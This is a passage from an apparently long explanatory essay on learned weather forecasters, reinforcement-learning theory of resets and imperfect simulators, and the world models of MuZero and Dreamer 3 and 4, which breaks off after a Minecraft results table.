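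GraphCast, from DeepMind, was one of the first learned systems to outperform the engineered ones. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *GraphCast* that the system beat the most accurate operational system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GraphCast gave only a single forecast. GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, produced a set of possible futures, called an *ensemble*, so forecasters could estimate how likely each outcome was.

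ECMWF began running its own learned system, AIFS, in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. AIFS trains first on reanalysis from 1979 to 2022 and then on more recent ECMWF operational records, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Haiden and Chevallier found in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based system for forecasts several days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement was equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. ECMWF reports that the 2026 version also forecasts waves and snow cover better than the physics-based model.

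Learned models have been especially good at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that, by September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had been more accurate on storm tracks that year than even the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf coast that October, conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the DeepMind model predicted from the outset that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, which it did.

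The learned systems have limits too. AIFS tends to underestimate how strong cyclones will become. It also works on a 31-kilometre grid, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based system indispensable for finer detail.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test, since a network might do badly on conditions outside its training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that learned models can't forecast such events. They tested four learned ensembles on the weather of 2022 rather than models that give a single forecast, which learn to predict an average of the possible futures and so flatten the extremes. The ensembles scored 18–34% better on record heat than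 ECMWF's physics-based ensemble two days ahead, and 2–10% better ten days ahead. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at two days.

The heat result depended partly on which record of past weather Van Velthoven and colleagues treated as the truth. When they used ECMWF's own analyses instead of the reanalysis that most of the learned models had trained on, three of the four generally lost their advantage on heat that only just broke a record, though not on more extreme heat. The result for heat is still fairly convincing, because Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, also found that learned ensembles were better on record heat, and readings from weather stations confirmed it.

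The networks still have not learned the atmosphere exactly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned forecasters lack the butterfly effect, because tiny starting errors grow far too slowly in them. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same fault in four recent models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this fault helps the forecasts. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the networks learn the average effect of those processes without the errors they would feed into the larger weather.

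They tested this on Pangu-Weather, a learned system that comes in versions with different time steps. The version that advances in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version had much more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Its forecasts may also have failed sooner because it feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. A second experiment supports their account better. In it, they trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, varying how much of the system the data included. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the model's error growth most accurately, but their forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on the coarsest data.

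It is also hard to tell how much of a forecast's error comes from the model and how much from the starting state. Vonich and Hakim used hindsight to adjust GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts matched what had happened, which cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and extended useful forecasts to about 30 days. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that the same adjusted states cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%. Many of the adjustments had evidently cancelled out GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the starting state, so the 30-day result does not show that better measurements could double the two-week limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adds that results from this version of GraphCast apply only to large-scale weather, since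 its grid is too coarse for anything smaller.

### Impossible to simulate, or only inexact

No simulator can compute whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now, or the full quantum state of a cup of tea. But an inexact simulator is good enough for many tasks. According to *Physical AI* (2026), rigid-body physics is enough for most walking robots and for picking up and placing rigid objects. Cloth, cables, food and soft tissue need models that can deform, and someone has to measure the stiffness and friction of the particular sponge or garment before trusting the results.

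Chaos and unmeasured states directly limit a simulator's use for lookahead, but a simulator used for practice only needs to produce realistic situations about as often as they occur in the world. A backgammon program can't predict the next roll of the dice, but it can train with simulated dice because each face only has to come up one time in six.

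## What theory says about learning from an imperfect simulator

Theorists have studied instant resets and exact predictions, two of the advantages AlphaZero got from its rules program. They have shown how much an agent gains from resets that let it choose where each attempt starts, and how much it can lose by practising in a simulator that is slightly wrong.

### Three kinds of access to an environment

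An agent with *online access* can only act and observe the result, and each new attempt begins from one of the task's usual starting states. A real robot arm learns this way. An agent with a *local simulator* can also return to any state it has already visited. An agent with a *generative model* can choose any state and action, including ones it has never encountered, and receive a sample of the next state and reward. A generative model in this sense need not produce images or video.

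Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, point out that a generative model often can't be provided, because the agent would have to know which states can exist. The arm would have to name joint speeds and cup positions that physics allows, or make up an image that its camera could record. A local simulator only has to save states as they occur.

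Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) point out in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that an agent that leaves the simulator can no longer reset to a chosen state, draw several outcomes of the same action, or run parallel copies of its world. A person who puts a cup back after each attempt only partly replaces a reset, because that person is part of the environment and takes time to act. In the real world, the rewards an agent receives while learning also count. Vandergrift and colleagues recall that some researchers called Go-Explore, a program that set records on Atari video games by returning to earlier states, a cheat. Vandergrift and colleagues think returning to earlier states was a fair way to beat a game, but would be a misleading way to test a method meant for real machines.

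Resets can greatly improve results in practice. Yin and colleagues let ordinary learning agents restart from the saved states they were most uncertain about. On Deep Sea, a test in which only one long sequence of correct moves earns the reward, many agents that scored zero without these restarts solved the task easily with them. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, a simple agent reached a superhuman score. The agents used resets only in training.

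### What resets make learnable

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a local simulator makes some large problems learnable under weaker assumptions than those in any previous result for online access. The first assumption is that the agent starts with a set of candidate functions that includes Q\*, though it needn't know which one is Q\*. Q\*(s,a) is the highest expected total reward the agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s. The second assumption, *coverability*, is that there is a fixed probability distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution gives it. If C is small, a new policy can't lead the agent somewhere entirely unfamiliar.

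Under these assumptions, the number of samples the agent needs grows as

H⁵ · C² · log|Q| / ε⁴

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in the task, |Q| is the number of candidate functions, and ε is how far the result may fall short of the best policy. This is far better than exponential growth, but it isn't cheap. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by 32.

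Resets help because they let the agent repeat an action from the same state. To test a candidate, the agent compares the candidate's value for an action with the reward plus the candidate's value for the next state. Suppose a grasp gives no immediate reward and leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth 0. A correct candidate values the grasp at 0.5, but each attempt differs from that by 0.5. The average squared error is therefore 0.25, and a wrong candidate could produce the same error. If the agent can reset, it can repeat the grasp 100 times and average the outcomes before comparing them with 0.5, which makes the difference almost disappear. Earlier methods for online access removed this noise by making much stronger assumptions about the candidates.

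The result applies when the arm's camera also records movement that has nothing to do with the cup but persists from one frame to the next, such as people walking behind the table. Mhammedi and colleagues were the first to show that agents with resets can learn in general problems of this kind, provided that each image reveals the state of the task and the agent's candidates include a correct way of reading that state from the image.

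The algorithm behind the theorem, however, would take an impractical amount of computation. A second algorithm, RVFS, combines search and learned values somewhat as AlphaZero does. It is efficient but needs stronger assumptions. Nobody has proved that resets are essential here, either. Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that online access would not be enough under the theorem's two assumptions.

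Later work found limits to what access can do. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has a set of candidate policies but no candidate value functions, and must find the best policy in the set. They constructed problems in which the number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though C is only 2 and the agent has a generative model. (The proof covers deterministic algorithms that return one of the candidate policies.)

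The construction works like a combination lock. At each step, one action keeps the agent on course and the other puts it permanently off course, and only the complete combination earns the reward. Every visit to a state produces a new image, so the agent can't tell whether it has gone wrong. Querying images directly doesn't help, because off-course images outnumber on-course ones by about 2ᴴ to one for a lock with H steps, or about a billion to one for 30 steps.

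The agent could have a flawless simulator of this lock and still not learn to open it in any reasonable time, so exact simulation is not sufficient for learning. This result doesn't contradict the theorem on resets, because a set of value functions that covered all these locks would be so large that even its logarithm would be exponential in H. Learning therefore depends on the agent's prior knowledge as much as on the queries it can make to the simulator.

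Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried giving the agent a well-spread set of starting states instead of a simulator. This fails in general too, but it works if the set of policies is closed under improvement, meaning that whenever a policy in the set can be improved at some step, the set also contains the improved version. Adding a local simulator removes this requirement, at least in environments where a small number of underlying states produce all the images, but the starting states must then satisfy a stricter condition. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) explains that when learning to classify examples, a single property of the set of candidates determines roughly how many examples a learner needs, whereas in reinforcement learning the answer also depends on how the agent may interact with its environment.

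### How small errors add up

An approximate simulator, such as a physics engine or a world model, lets a robot arm return to any saved state any number of times, which is not possible in the real world. But the arm then learns about a world that differs from the real one. The *simulation lemma* limits how much this difference can matter.

Let e be the model's largest single-step error, measured as the share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states. If a grasped cup really slips 10% of the time and the model predicts 11%, the error in that step is 0.01. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct. With discount γ, a policy's value then can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

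Write V(s) for the policy's true value from state s, and V̂(s) for its value in the model. P and P̂ are the true and modelled probabilities of each next state s′. Then

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the damage done by this step's prediction. The model misplaces at most a share e of the probability, and each misplaced share costs at most 1/(1 − γ), so this part is no larger than γe/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error that comes from later steps. If D is the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state, this part is no larger than γD. Therefore D ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γD, which rearranges to

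D ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

The square appears because an error can happen at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps and can affect the rewards for about as many steps afterwards. With γ = 0.99, a policy's value is at most 100. An error of 0.001 per step gives a bound of 9.9, which is useful, but an error of 0.01 gives 99, which is almost useless because two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound exaggerates. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, including the part that it has already misplaced. After t steps, the real and the modelled futures still agree on at least a share (1 − e)ᵗ of the probability. Counting this way gives

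D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because some models have errors this large. Suppose the real arm holds the cup forever and earns 1 at every step. In the model, the cup has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and once it slips, it stays on the floor. The true value is 100, but the model's value is 50.3.

All of this concerns one fixed policy. An agent that trains in the model ends up with the policy that looks best there, which may not be the best in reality. Lobel and Parr explain why this at most doubles the loss. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by D and overvalue the chosen one by D, so the chosen policy can be worse by up to 2D. For γ = 0.99 and a maximum value of 100, the figures are:

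| Error per step | Classical bound on D | Tight bound on D | Largest loss after optimising in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

The lemma shows that a perfect simulator is not strictly needed, because an agent trained in a model with a small enough error is certain to do nearly as well as one trained in a perfect simulator. But the error must be very small. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 out of 100, the error per step must be below about 0.026%.

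The lemma's bound can also be useless for physics engines. If an engine's prediction of where the cup stops is off by one millimetre, it has assigned all of the probability to the wrong state, so e is 1. In such cases, theorists measure error as a distance instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual result. If each step multiplies existing errors by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε, the total after H steps grows roughly as εLᴴ/(L − 1) when L is above 1. With ε at a tenth of a millimetre and L at 1.1, the prediction may be about 12 centimetres off after 50 steps. If L is 0.9, as it might be while the gripper's fingers push the cup into line, the error never exceeds one millimetre.

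World models show both patterns. In the *SmallWorlds* (2025) tests, one model was fairly accurate over short rollouts, but its errors grew exponentially with rollout length. Three others degraded much less. On a task with a spinning object, errors even fell towards the end, probably because the object came to rest.

### Errors that don't matter

The lemma covers the worst case, in which the model makes its largest error wherever the policy goes and every error affects the reward. In practice, a policy that always puts the cup down gently loses nothing if the model predicts thrown cups badly. An error that lowers the value of every option equally doesn't matter either.

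*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a definition. It starts with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. A model is *value equivalent* to reality if, for every policy and function in those sets, it gives the same sum of the expected reward and γ times the expected value of the next state. If a released cup is equally likely to come to rest on the left or right of a tray, and both places are worth 10, a model that always puts it on the left misplaces half of the probability. That is a large error by the standard of the simulation lemma, but the model still gives the correct expected value of 10, so the agent loses nothing by using it.

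A model can therefore leave out a lot, such as the ripples in the tea or the pattern on the cup. MuZero's learned model is one example. Grimm and colleagues also proved that when a network is too small to represent everything, training it to predict as accurately as possible can produce a model that is worse for planning than another the same network could have represented. In their experiments on small control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for ordinary prediction, especially when the models were small.

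We can safely leave details out of a model only if we know what it will be used for. Each independent value function that the model must serve rules out some models that would otherwise be adequate. If it must serve every policy and every function, only the perfect model is left. The worry about breadth can therefore be stated precisely: the more tasks a model must serve, the less it can leave out. The *policy emulator* that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use in their positive result is an intermediate case. It is a small artificial environment in which every policy in a given set has nearly the same value as in reality, and it need not reproduce anything else.

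### Short rollouts from real states

Even a model with compounding errors can be useful if the agent never follows it for long. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that starts from a state recorded in the real environment, runs the current policy in a learned model for a few steps, and then starts again from another recorded state. The recorded states come from every stage of the task, so the model never has to predict the whole task.

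Janner and colleagues first proved a lower limit on how well a policy would do in reality, given how well it did in these rollouts. The limit was highest when the rollouts had zero length, which meant not using the model at all. The proof assumed that the model would get much worse as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. When they measured this, they found that models trained on more data got worse more slowly. With the measured error in the formula, the model became worth using. For a one-step rollout, the revised formula requires the model's error under the new policy to be smaller than the difference between the new policy and the old one.

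The experiments used walking and hopping robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, which served as the real environment. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On the hopping robot, rollouts that grew from one step to 15 during training worked best, but one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The policies didn't appear to exploit the model, since it mostly underestimated their reward.

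Later work has made the case for short rollouts less clear. At the end of a rollout, the agent has to estimate the reward still to come, and it often overestimates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) notes that longer rollouts reduce the weight of this estimate. With γ = 0.99, the estimate is multiplied by 0.99 after one step but by only 0.13 after 200. The paper's method trains several models on the same data and stops a rollout when they disagree too much, usually after 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, whereas versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated values. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies,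 within the range tested, probably because a longer rollout is more likely to reach success, the only event that earned a reward. The best length seems to depend on how accurate the model is and how well the agent can detect where the model is inaccurate.

### How optimisation finds a model's errors

The simulation lemma can also make a model look safer than it is. It requires a bound on the model's error for every state and action, but engineers usually measure the average error on recorded data. An agent that optimises its policy in the model goes beyond the states and actions in those data, where the error may be larger.

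Suppose the arm can take a cup with a firm grip around the middle or pinch it by the rim. Engineers have recorded 1,000 attempts, of which 990 were firm grips, and fitted two models to them:

| | Firm grip | Rim pinch | Average error on the recorded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 30% | |
| Model A predicts | 79% | 90% | 1.6 points |
| Model B predicts | 70% | 40% | 10 points |

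Model A trains a worse agent than the cruder Model B, even though it looks much better because its only large error concerns an action that makes up 1% of the data. An agent trained in Model A will always pinch the rim, because the model predicts that this succeeds 90% of the time. It actually succeeds 30% of the time, which is 50 points worse than the firm grip. An agent trained in Model B will use the firm grip, so that model's errors don't lower its success rate.

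The problem gets worse with more options, even if the model isn't biased. Suppose 100 rarely tried grips all have the same true success rate, and the model's estimate for each is typically off by 10 points, independently and at random. The grip that looks best will, on average, look about 25 points better than it is. A training run that compares millions of slightly different policies has far more chances to pick one that the model overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the result in lookahead "hallucinating value", where a planner chooses sequences of actions that could never succeed in reality.

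*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real values. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies that an agent can adjust continuously, as it can with a neural network, unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The two policies may be almost equally good, and the theorem doesn't show that training will end at the worse one. The paper therefore also defines a version of exploitability that ignores small reversals, and uses the bound from Lobel and Parr to calculate a planning horizon within which larger ones can't occur.

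Engineers can make an agent less likely to exploit a model's errors by penalising actions for which several models' predictions differ. But the penalty can also keep the agent from discovering a better action, as Ni and colleagues showed with a choice between two actions. The recorded data covered only one of them, which gave a reward half the time. The models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried action, so an agent with a large enough penalty never tried it, even when it was much better. An agent without the penalty tried it briefly after training and then kept whichever action gave more reward. This agent did clearly better than the cautious one when the untried action was good and slightly worse when it was bad, although a robot may break a cup during even a brief trial of a bad action.

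### Why some real data or prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose the arm's records contain only firm grips, which succeed half the time, and no rim pinches. A pinch might succeed 10% of the time or 90% of the time. The records would be the same in either case, so a method that learns only from them must choose the pinch with the same probability q in both. Compared with always choosing the better grip, it loses 40q percentage points of success in the first case and 40(1 − q) in the second. Whatever q is, at least one of these losses is 20 points or more. More computation or longer practice in a simulator built from the same records can't guarantee a smaller loss.

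A few real attempts would help the arm choose correctly. If it tried the pinch five times and adopted it only after three or more successes, it would make the wrong choice less than 1% of the time in either world. MBPO does this on a larger scale by repeatedly collecting real data with its latest policy and retraining the model on them, so that the model improves in the states the policy now visits.

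Prior knowledge can replace some of those attempts. An engineer who knows the friction of the glaze and the weight of the cup could rule out one of the two worlds without breaking anything. The rules of Go are the extreme case, because they settle every such question in advance. A simulator for a physical task can be wrong in many ways and still produce a good policy, but its information about the actions that matter has to come from outside it. The theoretical bounds can't be used to calculate how many real attempts a kitchen robot would need, because they depend on quantities such as C and e that nobody knows how to measure for a kitchen.

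## Experiments in games where the agent had to learn the rules

Games allow a direct test of world models, because researchers can compare a learned model with the true rules and measure how much worse an agent plays when it uses the learned model. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, is the closest comparison with AlphaZero because it kept AlphaZero's search and training cycle almost unchanged but searched with a learned model instead of the programmed rules. Later experiments in the video game Minecraft led to Dreamer 4, an agent that trained without playing the game.

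### How MuZero searches without a board

MuZero has three parts, which are all neural networks:

s₀ = h(observations so far)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The representation function h turns the agent's observations (in Go, the last eight positions) into a *hidden state* s₀, an array of about 92,000 numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, as AlphaZero's network did.

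To examine a sequence of three moves, the search applies g three times. Each application turns one array of numbers into another, without placing a stone. The search selects which moves to try with nearly the same formula as AlphaZero.

Suppose training picks move 50 of a finished game. The function h encodes the position before that move. Training then feeds g the next five moves of the game, one at a time, and f makes a forecast from each of the six hidden states. For Go, the loss is

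Σₖ [ (zₖ − vₖ)² − Σₐ πₖ(a) log pₖ(a) ] + c‖θ‖², with k from 0 to 5

where zₖ is the final result for the player to move at step k, and πₖ is the list of probabilities that the search produced at that point in the game. The terms for k = 0 are the same as in AlphaZero's loss. The other five pairs of terms train g. In Atari games, which award points along the way, another term penalises errors in the predicted reward.

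The aim is a value-equivalent model, so this loss does not require a hidden state to resemble the board. If g mishandles a capture at move 52, the forecasts for later moves will tend to be wrong, and training will correct g.

### MuZero against AlphaZero, and on Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero at 800 simulations a move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though its network did less computation for each position. They suggest that MuZero's hidden state carries some of the analysis forward from one move to the next, which a plain board position can't do.

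MuZero was also tested with longer searches in Go. It had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and its model had been trained to predict only five moves ahead. With up to 10 seconds a move, it still played as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. A search 100 times longer applies the model to its own output many more times. In Go, the model's errors evidently didn't grow as in the worst case of the simulation lemma, because that should have ruined the longer searches.

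Results on Atari were more mixed. MuZero learned each of 57 games from screen images and the score. It beat the previous best method on 42 of them, and its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, with random play counted as zero. But longer searches helped much less than in Go. The average score rose until the search used about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. There may also have been less to gain, since the network already played well without any search.

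MuZero scored below the human tester on six games. It got no points in the standard test on Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which a simple agent with resets reached a superhuman score. Beating the tester is also weak evidence that a program is superhuman. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists human record scores beside those of ordinary players. On Ms. Pac-Man, the ordinary player scored 6,952, MuZero scored 243,401 and the human record was 290,090, although MuZero's games stopped after 30 minutes and record attempts may have lasted longer. The board-game results are therefore better evidence that an agent can become superhuman with a learned model.

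### What MuZero still took from the true rules

The summary of the MuZero paper describes the program as having no knowledge of the game rules, but the appendix is more precise. AlphaZero's search took three things from the rules program: the next position, the legal moves in every position it examined, and whether the game was over. Of these, MuZero's search received only the legal moves in the actual position on the board. When looking further ahead, it could examine illegal moves, but the network soon learned to give them very little probability because they never occurred in its training games. The search could also continue past the end of a game, so the network was trained to keep predicting the same result there.

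In the training games, a program with the true rules carried out each move, ended the game and determined the winner, as it had for AlphaZero. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's TPUs generated these games while 16 trained the network. The designers also used some knowledge of the rules to choose the network's inputs. For chess, they supplied the last 100 positions instead of eight so that the network could predict draws correctly.

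MuZero therefore planned without a simulator but still needed one for training. On the physical Go board described earlier, it would avoid the half a million years of setting up positions for the search, but it would still need about 1,100 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in three days.

On Atari, MuZero used 20 billion frames for each game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 1% of that, 200 million frames or about 39 days of play. It repeatedly searched old games again with its latest network, which gave it better training targets without new play. Its median score was still 731% on a scale where the human tester gets 100%, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

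### What the learned model contained

A strong player doesn't necessarily have an accurate model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents on each task and compared the rewards that the learned model predicted with the true ones.

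Predictions a step or two ahead were highly accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had produced the training data. The model was least accurate on action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policy that the same agent learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because the search may not rate a much better strategy as better.

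He and colleagues then ran the search with either the learned model or the true one. In some searches they removed the network's move probabilities, so that familiar actions were not favoured. With the learned model, these unguided searches failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout. On the cart they worked somewhat, but far less well than with the true model. When the move probabilities guided the search, the learned model improved play on the cart and the spacecraft, though by less than the true model did. On Breakout, guided search with the learned model never did better than the network playing without search.

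The test was harder than MuZero's normal search because He and colleagues replaced the network's value estimates with long random rollouts in the model. Still, the result helps explain why MuZero doesn't usually exploit its model's errors. The move probabilities keep the search close to what the agent already does, where the model has had the most data. The disadvantage is that the search rarely discovers anything very different.

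In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured where search helped MuZero most. They used eight tasks, including 9-by-9 Go, and a scale on which random play scored 0% and full MuZero 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and didn't search at all during play had a median score of 46.7%. Adding deeper search raised the median to 68.5% when it was used only to compute the training targets, and to 66.7% when it was used only to choose moves during training. They concluded that planning is most useful during learning, and that looking two steps ahead is often enough, surprisingly even in Go. If so, MuZero's model could be useful even if its long-range predictions were poor.

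Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Planning with a good enough model made up for small differences from the training mazes, but it didn't produce strong play in very different ones. This supports the worry about breadth, since an agent that plans with a learned model doesn't automatically cope with a new environment.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to turn the hidden states back into boards and screens to see what the states contained. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row), the reconstructed boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry by 20 moves ahead. In Atari games, small moving objects were reconstructed worst. The ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pac-Man, even before the model had predicted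 anything.

One Gomoku search contained impossible positions, including a stone on an occupied point and a line of five that White completed after Black had already won. White's extra move did no harm because the forecast was still a win for Black. Forecasts generally stayed accurate for about ten moves after a game ended.

Guei and colleagues argue that the search corrects many of the model's errors by averaging. If one forecast is 0.3 too high and the next is 0.3 too low, their average is right. In Go, averages over several steps were much more accurate than single forecasts. Averaging doesn't help if the errors are all in the same direction, as they seemed to be in Pong, where it made little difference. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but searches with thousands of simulations per move made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The networks were much smaller than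 DeepMind's, so the point at which search became harmful may not be the same for the original MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues found the same contrast between board games and Atari.

Recovering a board from a network's hidden state doesn't prove that the network has learned the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the example of OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello. A version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games once researchers replaced even a small fraction of the moves with other legal ones. It also treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. A network can apparently score almost perfectly on familiar games by memorising common sequences. MuZero's training games include many exploratory moves, which should reduce this problem, but He and colleagues' results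 suggest that they don't eliminate it.

The original MuZero also had an easier kind of task than most real-world tasks. According to *SkyNet* (2026), it succeeded in games with perfect information and little or no chance. A later version, Stochastic MuZero, can handle chance events such as drawing a card. The original method has no way to handle hidden information, such as an opponent's cards or, for a robot arm, the weight of a cup it hasn't yet lifted.

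### Dreamer 3 and the Minecraft diamond

Minecraft is closer to the real world in this respect because players see only what is in front of them. It takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks that players can dig up, place and turn into tools. To get a diamond, a player starting with nothing has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone, make a stone pickaxe, dig iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

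Dreamer 3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learned to do this from scratch. It alternated between playing the real game and practising in a world model that it trained on its own experience. The world model compressed each image into a short description, then predicted the next description, the reward, and whether the game would continue. The policy practised on imagined rollouts that started from recorded moments of real play and lasted about 15 steps, which is less than a second at 20 steps a second. A separate network estimated the rewards that would come later. During real play, the agent chose actions without looking ahead, so it used the model's predictions only for training.

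Hafner and colleagues trained ten Dreamer 3 agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond, and none of the other methods in the comparison found any. Finding one in 1,400 hours is still a modest achievement, and by the end of training, Dreamer 3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes.

The agent's task was also easier than a human player's. The agent received a list of its possessions as well as an image, made each tool with a single command, and could break blocks without holding down a key for several seconds. It also received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond.

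### Dreamer 4, which never played the game in training

Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned without any practice of its own in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid human players. Each recording included the video, the mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as mining a block. Training had three phases.

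In the world-model phase, one network learned to compress video frames and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the second network by adding noise to the compressed frames and having it restore the originals. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four steps. It can produce 21 frames a second on a single GPU, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

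The next phase turned this network into an agent. Given a task, such as mining iron ore, it learned to predict what the human players doing that task did next. It also learned to predict rewards, based on event logs that marked when a player had succeeded. This produced a policy that imitated people and a reward model that could score imagined play.

Only the third phase was imagination training. The agent started from recorded moments and continued them inside the world model, which no longer changed. For each step t, training calculated

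Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where r is the predicted reward, c is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and v is a learned estimate of the rewards still to come. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on the rest of the imagined rollout instead of on that estimate. If R was higher than v, training made the action more likely. If it was lower, training made the action less likely.

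Two precautions made it harder for the policy to exploit the model. First, a penalty kept the policy close to the one that imitated people, an effect similar to that of the move probabilities in MuZero's search. Second, half of the training sequences in the second phase showed players completing one of the tasks, and Hafner and colleagues didn't train the world model's predictions on that half. A model trained on too many successes might have predicted success too often.

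The agent played the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. The first three agents only imitated people. One learned from scratch, one started from Google's Gemma 3 (a model pretrained on text and images), and one started from Dreamer 4's world model. The agent in the last row also had imagination training.

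| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from the world model | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

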